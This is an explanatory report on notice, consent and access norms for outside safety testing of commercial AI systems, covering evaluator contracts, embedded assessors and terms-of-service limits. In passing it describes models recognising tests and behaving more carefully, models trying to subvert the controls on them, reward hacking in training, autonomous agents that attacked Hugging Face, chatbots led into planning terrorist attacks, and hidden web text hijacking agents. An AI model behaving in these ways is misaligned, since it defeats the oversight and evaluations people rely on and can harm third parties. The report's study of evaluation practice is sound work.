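# Notice, consent and access norms for third-party safety testing of commercial AI systems

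## Who tests commercial AI systems from outside, and what is disputed

Third-party safety testing is testing of an AI system by someone other than the company that built it, to learn how readily the system causes or contributes to harm. The third-party evaluator may be one person or a large institute. It may work under contract with the developer, even for a fee, or the developer may know nothing about the test until the results appear. Some tests result in a private message to the developer, and others in a public rating, which is a published score, grade or ranking of named AI systems or the companies that make them.

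There is no settled norm for whether an evaluator should warn the developer before testing, show it sample questions, ask its permission, or send it the findings before publication. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observed from their own and their colleagues' experience that researchers who test AI systems differ widely on such basics, including whether and when to notify a company before publishing.

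In outline, the tester gives the system a chosen input and judges whether the system handles it correctly. Some inputs are plainly dangerous, such as a request for ways to hurt oneself. Others are innocent but risky, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a question about the right dose of a drug.

### The evaluators

Nonprofits do much of the outside testing of the most capable ("frontier") models. Among the best known is METR, which assesses what these models can do and how far people can trust them. University groups tend to build standard tests and run them on many models. For example, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models from different developers on five sets of questions covering six kinds of harm, including violence and deception. Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests models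 before release. Security researchers, who find and report weaknesses in software, now test AI systems too.

Consumer groups test the products a family or school would buy. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, rates AI products for children and models its method on car crash tests, according to its *AI products need a key benchmark*. Commercial firms also publish ratings. The security startup Gray Swan runs new models through tests it keeps private, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* held 78 model reports at the start of December 2026.

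Outside testers are independent of developers to different degrees. Common Sense Media's AI institute takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it rates, though it keeps sole control of its findings. Testers who fund their own work may still depend on a developer's goodwill for more access than a customer has.

### Why developers' own tests are not enough

Developers test their systems heavily before release and know them better than outsiders do. One objection to relying on their tests alone is that a company that wants to ship a product also decides whether it is safe to ship. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. Even a company with perfect motives has blind spots, because its staff share assumptions and cannot foresee every way people will use the product.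 The paper points to government testers in both countries who found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. OpenAI lists protection against blind spots among its reasons for inviting outside experts.

Each developer also picks its own tests, so buyers cannot compare one company's results with another's. According to a 2024 count cited by Kaiyom and colleagues, researchers had published 102 sets of safety questions since 2018, and evaluations of leading models had used 12. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves."

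Outside testing also has weaknesses. Most evaluators have no more access than an ordinary user, and a company can change its product the week after a test. UK AISI, the British government's institute, considers the science of evaluation too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

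### With the developer's help, or through a customer account

Public argument about outside testing often runs together two quite different situations.

In one kind of testing, the developer gives the evaluator access, usually to a model that is not yet on sale. Black-box access covers only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the reasoning the model writes before it answers. White-box access covers the full model, including its internals. Some developers have also begun to admit evaluators into the company itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and a month later OpenAI named METR and three other organisations as "embedded assessors". Nobody disputes notice or consent in this kind of testing, since it cannot start without them. The disputes are over terms, especially publication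 review, which is a developer's contractual right to read, redact or approve the report before release. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish.

In the other situation, the product is already on the market, and the evaluator signs up and accepts the terms of service like any other customer. If it does not tell the developer, the test is unannounced. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and programmes for the US Congress, ran such a test on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. They got each of the four to produce a plan for a terrorist attack in under twelve hours, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. The companies'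 replies, which the GAO printed in its report, show what developers dislike about such tests. Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it could not verify it. Google said the investigators had used earlier models.

Unlike invited testers, those who use customer accounts also risk legal action or losing their accounts. The terms of service forbid many of the prompts that a safety test needs, so the developer may close the account or, in principle, sue. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed two protections for good-faith testers. A legal safe harbor is a promise or law that protects them from legal action if they meet stated conditions. A technical safe harbor is a developer's promise not to suspend or block their accounts.

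Testing from inside a company and testing through a customer account reveal different things, so neither can replace the other. An evaluator working from inside may learn how a model came to behave as it does but never see the product as a fifteen-year-old user would, with the app's filters and default settings in place. An evaluator with a customer account sees only that product. They cannot examine models that a company uses only internally, which some evaluators now regard as the greater worry. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Norms for rating products on sale, the main subject here, do not cover internal models.

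### Flaw reports and public ratings

Testers of AI now use "flaw" broadly, to mean any behaviour of a system that creates or signals a risk of harm, including security holes and a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. A flaw report describes one such behaviour, how to reproduce it and how bad it might be, and goes first to whoever can fix it. Security researchers have an established routine for this, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed or fixed delay, by which time a fix should be available. The routine only partly fits AI. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that with AI it is often unclear whom to tell, because a weakness in a model that other companies build on affects all of them as well as the developer.

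Public ratings, unlike flaw reports, are for people choosing between products or deciding whether to allow one in a classroom. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index to help users and decision-makers choose a model, scoring how reliably each refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An OpenAI guide to evaluation reports similarly distinguishes testing how well a safeguard withstands an attack from comparing how different models perform under equivalent conditions. One reproducible failure is enough for a flaw report, but a ranking means little unless every product gets the same questions, settings and grading.

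Early notice affects flaw reports and ratings differently. A flaw report is meant to get the flaw fixed, and early notice lets the developer do that. But if the developer learns a rating's questions early and fixes its answers to them, the score rises and a buyer may learn nothing about the rest of the product. The custom of telling the developer first therefore makes sense for flaws but needs a separate justification for ratings. In practice the two overlap, because a team that runs thousands of prompts for a rating will usually find some replies that need fixing at once.

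### One rating from start to finish

Suppose a consumer group called Plumbline decides to rate how six chatbots answer questions about medicines. One of them is Tilly, from a company called Orrin. The names and numbers are invented, but several steps follow the process in Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

Over the winter, Plumbline's staff and two pharmacists write 440 questions. In one, a user has already taken a double dose of a painkiller and asks whether it is safe to take more. The pharmacists write down what a safe answer must contain. Plumbline keeps 400 questions as held-out items, which no developer sees, so that nobody can tune a chatbot to them. The other 40 are similar enough to serve as practice items for developers. Plumbline must first decide whether to share these practice items. Sending them to the six companies reveals that a test is coming, so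 a group that wants surprise has to either publish its samples well ahead, without a test date, or withhold them.

In March a researcher buys a Tilly subscription with an ordinary bank card and accepts Orrin's terms of service. Plumbline could write to Orrin before then. If it only tells Orrin that it will test Tilly this spring, it is giving advance notice, and Orrin need not answer. If it asks for permission, it is seeking consent and must decide what to do if Orrin refuses. Running the test and publishing the result can require separate permissions, and a company might allow the test but not publication. Notice can also vary in detail. Naming the season gives Orrin time to prepare, while naming the account would let Orrin's staff treat that account differently from others. Common Sense Media asks the company for information before testing and proceeds whether or not it replies, which amounts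 to giving notice without asking for consent.

A chatbot can answer the same question well one time and badly the next, so Plumbline puts each of the 400 questions to Tilly ten times, for a total of 4,000 replies, and does the same with the other five products. The researcher logs the date and, where the app displays it, the model version. Orrin's automated monitoring may flag the account for its unusual run of overdose questions. Tilly may also show signs of recognising the questions as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may answer more carefully than it would for a real patient.

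The pharmacists grade the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them, and they mark 360 of Tilly's 4,000 replies (9 per cent) as unsafe. Plumbline's last decision is whether to give pre-publication notice, which means telling Orrin what it found before telling the public. It might send only the score, which Orrin could hardly check, or the full transcripts, which would expose the held-out items and spoil them for next year. It could compromise by sending a sample of the failures. A particular phrasing makes Tilly recommend a fatal dose almost every time. That is too urgent to wait for the decision about notice, so Plumbline could report it to Orrin straight away as a flaw, separately from the rating.

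Plumbline publishes the table in June, with the method and test dates. Orrin has no agreement giving it publication review, so it cannot edit the text. Plumbline may still correct factual errors that Orrin points out, print Orrin's reply, and note any repairs Orrin made after the test. Common Sense Media also considers factual corrections and notes changes made after testing, but gives companies no right to approve or edit.

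### What each party stands to gain or lose

Advance notice lets a developer check that the evaluator is testing the current version with sensible settings, and helps it avoid mistaking a tester for a criminal. Practice items show the developer what the test is about and let it object to a badly framed question while the question can still be changed. They also put the developer at a disadvantage if its rivals train on them and it does not. The right to refuse consent would give the developer the most control, but any good score would then look like one it had allowed. Pre-publication notice lets the developer correct mistakes and begin repairs before journalists ask about the findings, though it can no longer claim that it did not know about them.

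Evaluators who notify a company before testing are less likely to lose their accounts partway through, and those with written consent are safer still. But evaluators who give notice cannot be sure they are testing the same product customers get, and those who wait for permission may end up without results for the least willing companies. Sharing practice items takes work, since someone must write extra questions that resemble the real ones without revealing them, but it may prevent complaints that the test was a trap. Notice before publication helps evaluators catch their own errors, though it also gives an unhappy company time to apply pressure.

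The public wants a rating that predicts how the product will behave at home, and it wants the product to get better. Advance notice and practice items can help improve the product but make the rating a worse predictor. If Orrin responds by improving how Tilly handles medicines in general, everyone who uses it benefits, but if Orrin only drills Tilly on 40 sample questions, the rating improves and the chatbot's behavior at home does not. If testing required a company's consent, readers would see ratings only of companies that cooperate. Notice before publication also means that people keep asking Tilly about painkillers without the warning while Orrin reviews the findings, though a short delay may keep a dangerous phrasing from spreading before Orrin has fixed the problem.

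## What evaluators get and what they sign in access agreements

Developers can give evaluators things no customer can buy, such as an unreleased model, a version without its safety filters, or records of how the company trained it. In return, the evaluator signs a contract promising to keep what it learns confidential and usually agrees to let the developer review its findings before publication. Since late 2025, developers and evaluators have disclosed more about these contracts, so outsiders can now compare what evaluators receive with what they give up.

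### Three levels of access

Companies and evaluators have lacked a common way to describe how much access a test involves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. It considers separately what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator about the model, and how long the test lasts. It then defines three access levels, AL1, AL2 and AL3.

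At AL1 the evaluator has black-box access and minimal information. It gets the same view of the model as a customer, but before release and sometimes with fewer restrictions. The developer may provide a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, or switch off the classifiers that screen dangerous questions. Comparing that version with the normal one shows how much of the protection comes from the filters. Some evaluators at this level can also read the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, although other testers count that as grey-box access. The reasoning helps them distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk. However, the evaluator sees only a sample of replies, which may not include rare behaviours.

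AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. Suppose a model begins a dangerous answer once in 5,000 tries. A black-box tester would need thousands of tries to have a good chance of seeing it, while a tester with log-probabilities could calculate the chance of that particular opening from a single prompt. The added information may include the company's own test results and details of its safeguards, so evaluators can look for what the company's staff missed. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for releases that are much more capable than the last.

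At AL3, evaluators have white-box access and comprehensive information. They can inspect the model's internal activity and train it further to test whether a determined attacker could bring out a skill hidden by its refusals. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate risk assessments and suggest it when a release decision depends on the result. They match the three levels to phrases in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

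More access should make evaluators less likely to miss a danger, or to overstate one because they lacked the time or context to check. It also exposes more of the developer's secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size, and an evaluator who has examined the safety classifiers learns something about how to bypass them. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Someone at the company also has to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries already manage such risks, for example with temporary accounts, document rooms on company premises and a single liaison officer. That seems right for the leaks, but the developer still has to do the extra work, often without any legal duty to admit evaluators.

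Higher levels of access are less useful for consumer ratings. Charnock and colleagues list two drawbacks of testing only the commercial product: its filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage limits may prevent the tester from running enough trials. Only the usage limits are a real drawback for someone rating a product, because the filters are part of what the buyer gets.

### How many days a test lasts

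Evaluators invited to test a model before release have often had only a few days. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no time, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluator with a few days of access can run its existing tests but has little time to design new ones for the specific model. If it discovers halfway through that its grading was faulty, it may not have time to start again. A longer window makes both possible, but each extra day takes up the developer's staff time and may delay its launch while rivals go ahead with theirs.

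Evaluators can gain time by starting before the model is finished. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved partway through development) as well as the final candidates for launch. However, results from an early checkpoint may not hold for the version that customers get.

Apollo Research now thinks that testing the final version of a model would be inadequate even with more time. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: models in internal use pose a danger; much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can see by prompting a model; and models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo's example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform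 for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

This is a strong argument for admitting evaluators earlier, but it concerns what happens inside companies. Evaluators testing a product on sale have no contractual deadline and can continue as long as the developer sells the product and leaves their accounts open.

### What OpenAI's contracts require

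OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes illustrative excerpts from the company's agreements with outside assessors. The full contracts may contain other terms that soften the excerpted ones. Most of the effect of the excerpted terms comes from a few definitions.

The first excerpt allows the evaluator, whom the contract calls the "Supplier", to use its work for research, academic publication and teaching on three conditions. The use must not be commercial. It must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand. And the evaluator must submit the text for "review and approval in writing" before it publishes or discloses anything. In the terms of the notice debate, this last condition is a full consent requirement. The excerpt gives OpenAI no deadline for answering. OpenAI describes its reviews as checks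 for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit its reasons for refusing.

The second excerpt defines confidential information very broadly. The definition covers anything the evaluator learns while doing the work about OpenAI's business, products, techniques or research, as well as the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Information is exempt if it is already public, if the evaluator already had it, or if it came properly from someone else. An evaluator bound by this wording would probably need OpenAI's permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had refused to approve a report.

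The contract defines a model, or an individual version or snapshot of one, as "non-public" if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. A non-public model's outputs are confidential, and so is anything the evaluator discovers by using it.

Suppose a company called Orrin, which makes the chatbot Tilly, gives the consumer group Plumbline early access on these terms. In May, Plumbline tests a snapshot of the next Tilly and finds that 9 per cent of its answers about medicines are unsafe. If Orrin launches exactly that snapshot in June, the rule for unreleased models no longer applies, though Plumbline still needs written approval to publish. If Orrin retrains Tilly and launches a different snapshot, the 9 per cent figure stays confidential because the May version was never released. That may be reasonable, since no customer will ever use that version. But if Orrin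 keeps the new Tilly for its own staff, the model still counts as unreleased and the finding stays confidential, even though people are using the model every day.

A third excerpt is less restrictive. It refers to a "Researcher" where the others refer to a "Supplier", so it seems to come from a different kind of agreement. Most confidentiality duties end two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Researchers may also publish noncommercial results without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. This exception is sensible because anyone with an account could have produced the same results. Researchers may also make disclosures that a law or court requires, provided they try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

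OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, in cash or in free use of its models, and some decline it. Payment does not depend on the result. OpenAI also names three reports that were published after its review, by METR, Apollo Research and a company called Irregular. So the review has not blocked every report, but outsiders cannot tell how many never appeared or what the first drafts of approved reports contained.

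### Time to fix, and a minimum standard

OpenAI described a somewhat different arrangement in September 2026, when it published four areas it wants outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports this argument and whether staff kept to the safety case's conditions. Another area is a model's safeguards, which assessors would attack using grey-box access. Under the principles, a developer gets time to fix problems assessors find before they publish them, and it may request redactions.

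A right to request redactions is weaker than a right to approve the whole text, so evaluators gained something on paper. It is harder to judge whether they also gain from a period for the developer to fix problems. The 2025 excerpts do not mention one, but a developer that can withhold approval indefinitely can already take as long as it wants. A stated period helps the evaluator only if it ends on a known date, as the fixed delays in software security do.

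The AI Evaluator Forum had published a standard, AEF-1, the year before. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote one of them, "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and object that the standard does not specify when each kind of access is necessary. The word "sufficient" is indeed open to dispute. Still, they expect such standards to save both sides time in negotiation. A standard also gives evaluators a common form for reporting the conditions they worked under, which may be more useful to readers than the minimum conditions themselves.

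### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the two largest American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each promised to go further by admitting "embedded" evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to admit embedded evaluators too, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

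Anthropic's main arrangement so far is with METR. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

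OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each of which has a separate job. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them "pilot assessors" and sets out protocols on scope, security, disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, the longest documented stay by an evaluator. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during use within the company, and whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports.

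Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the models' raw chains of thought, as well as transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

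METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and the model may learn to earn the reward in unwanted ways. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also mentions a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Advice on improving a company's training is useful, but it is not an outside judgment on whether the company is safe.

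### What embedded evaluators may publish

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential. They fix the worst feature of the 2025 excerpts, which could leave evaluators unable to say that anything was missing.

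Under a stricter rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can look for the gap in the logs if it has access to them. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

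The rule has some justification, because employees misremember, and one person's remark about a large company can be wrong without being dishonest. But it also gives the company control over the evidence that embedded evaluators are there to collect, which nobody can get by prompting a model from outside.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can see it before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may study an internal-only model but may not publish any results about it, much as in the 2025 definition of non-public models. Readers will therefore see results only for models they can already use and test themselves.

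Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, it may go to the committee directly. Nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation decides these disputes, so Transluce's remaining option is to tell the public about the restriction.

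OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", which give a developer time to act on a finding before it becomes public, and cool-off periods related to conflicts of interest. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its working conditions.

### What redaction does to a report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, gives the clearest view so far of how much a developer can redact. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they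 covered.

For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, well beyond the narrow categories in its October announcement. The assessment may have had separate terms, but anyone relying on the announcement alone would have expected a fuller report.

The redactions did not keep METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company that wanted only a favorable review would have had reason to suppress the second judgment.

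Readers still have to take METR's word for much of it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, objected to this kind of reliance weeks before the two reports appeared. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" or "audit" safety in the usual sense. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An evaluator's verdict is therefore largely a judgment, and others need to see the evidence to develop standards from it. METR gave her argument some support when it noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about them.

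Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Letting evaluators see this information and report their reasoned conclusions is meant to be the next best option. The argument is reasonable for a training method that a rival could copy, but weaker for facts such as how often a model misbehaved or how long a monitor was off, which help readers judge the company and are of little use to a competitor.

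The deeper an evaluator's access, the more of its evidence the developer has grounds to remove. A tester with a customer account can publish every transcript because it has seen nothing secret, but most of what a METR researcher sees on an Anthropic laptop is secret. METR tried a compromise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participating developer, the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report covering all the developers.

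### Promised access and actual access

Critics of OpenAI's programme compare it with Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors have narrow assignments and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee cannot raise a worry with Apollo in confidence.

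In reply, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September, before it gave METR wider access than OpenAI has given anyone so far.

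Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI has not kept the pledge. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. After the pilot, Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

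### When the developer changes its mind

None of these arrangements gives the evaluator a right of access. Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the programme, Apollo complained that the company had narrowed Apollo's assignment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training." OpenAI had said Apollo would have models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might now be unable to reach a definitive result.

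Apollo went ahead with the pilot even though it had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The decision is understandable, because refusing would have left it with a few days of testing before each launch. But a minimum standard such as AEF-1 can do little to improve conditions if evaluators accept terms below their own minimum. Apollo did keep the right to describe the limits in public, and the public knows of the dispute because Apollo spoke about it.

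Employees who deal with evaluators can also lose their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to NPR, he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

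The public evidence does not settle which account is right. A company may dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and a real breach could happen in a conversation with an evaluator. But the three said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees questioned by evaluators now have to wonder which answers the company would later treat as a breach. Von Arx told NPR that evaluators find their blind spots through such conversations.

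## Testing without an agreement under terms of service and computer law

An evaluator that tests through a customer account keeps control of its report, but the developer's terms of service and attached usage policy still bind it. A developer that detects a forbidden test can close the account. It might also sue, though its legal grounds are weaker than many testers fear, at least in the United States.

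### Clauses that a safety test can break

OpenAI has the most direct rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, lists "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" as forbidden uses, alongside terrorism and weapons development. The ban is at least a year old, since *Usage policies* (2025) contained the same words. Neither version defines them. "Unsolicited safety testing" presumably means testing that OpenAI did not request, which would cover almost any independent safety rating of ChatGPT. The clause could also mean using ChatGPT to probe somebody else's system, but that is less likely because it appears next to the item on OpenAI's own safeguards.

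The 2026 policy also allows customers to use OpenAI's models for "model evaluation and benchmarking". This permission appears in a passage about training rival models and applies only within OpenAI's limits on such training. Testers can rely on it to compare chatbots' skill at mathematics. It is less clear whether they can rely on it to compare how chatbots handle suicidal users, because another passage counts against that.

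Other clauses restrict how testers work, whatever they are testing. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual customers outside Europe, forbid people to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" or to bypass rate limits or safety measures. Customers must register with accurate information and may not share a login.

Suppose Orrin, the invented maker of the chatbot Tilly, has the same terms. The consumer group Plumbline wants 4,000 replies from each of six chatbots. Using a script to collect them through Tilly's app would break the extraction clause, even if every question were harmless. Typing the questions by hand, at one a minute, would take 400 hours across the six products, and Plumbline's staff could not split the work by sharing an account.

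Plumbline could instead use the API, which lets other software send prompts to a model. Developers build APIs for automated use, although they still set limits. In mid-2025, OpenAI's contract for business customers allowed them to extract data only in the ways the service itself provides. But an API usually bypasses the app and its filters and default settings, so Plumbline would be rating a somewhat different product from the one a family uses.

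Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from intentionally bypassing guardrails, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", unless Anthropic has authorised it first. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026 in its *Anthropic API usage policy*. Customers may not use several accounts to avoid detection or open a new one after a ban. The policy also forbids "sustained and needless" cruelty towards the models, so a tester playing a bullying user would have to argue that the bullying was needed.

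The difference in wording matters for a test like Plumbline's. Anthropic's clause probably does not prohibit asking Claude whether it is safe to take more painkillers after a double dose, because the question does not bypass anything. Whether OpenAI's clause applies depends on why someone is asking. A worried patient may ask ChatGPT the same question, but Plumbline would be carrying out unsolicited safety testing by asking it.

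The best comparison available for Google and xAI is a year old. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five companies prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching guardrails and evading bans. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit important research into how easily guardrails fail. They found Anthropic's terms the most extensive. Google's were broad and spread across several documents, and customers had to work out which ones governed Gemini.

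Meta was not in that comparison. Its September 2024 usage policy for the Llama 3.2 models prohibited circumventing their safety measures. But people can download Llama models and run them on their own computers, so Meta had no account to close and could only withdraw the licence.

### Exceptions for research

All these companies can make exceptions, but testers usually have to ask for them. OpenAI grants them case by case to "specific partners", after considering who they are, what they want to do and what precautions they will take. It may require written terms, and the permission covers only the approved use. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for jailbreaking (using prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). It also runs programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* concerns only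 government customers. xAI's policy of January 2025 exempted its official red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and anyone else with the company's permission.

In the December 2024 version of its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, Google said it might make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm. This comes closest to a research exception, but a tester cannot know in advance whether Google will apply it.

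Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, a forbidden test becomes permissible only with the company's consent, so giving notice is not enough. A group that tells OpenAI it will run such a safety test on ChatGPT in the spring, and goes ahead without waiting for an answer, would still breach the contract. The public debate is about whether evaluators should ask permission, but these contracts already require them to.

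OpenAI (2026) invites some outside testing through the Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March, which pays people who report certain risks, such as hidden text on a web page that hijacks a customer's AI agent. The hijack must work at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk, and OpenAI's policy for cataloguing technical vulnerabilities excludes them too. Bounties suit flaw reports much better than ratings, so if Plumbline took part in a programme like this, its overall score for Tilly would have no obvious place. The one phrasing that nearly always produces a fatal dose might qualify, because OpenAI will consider other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

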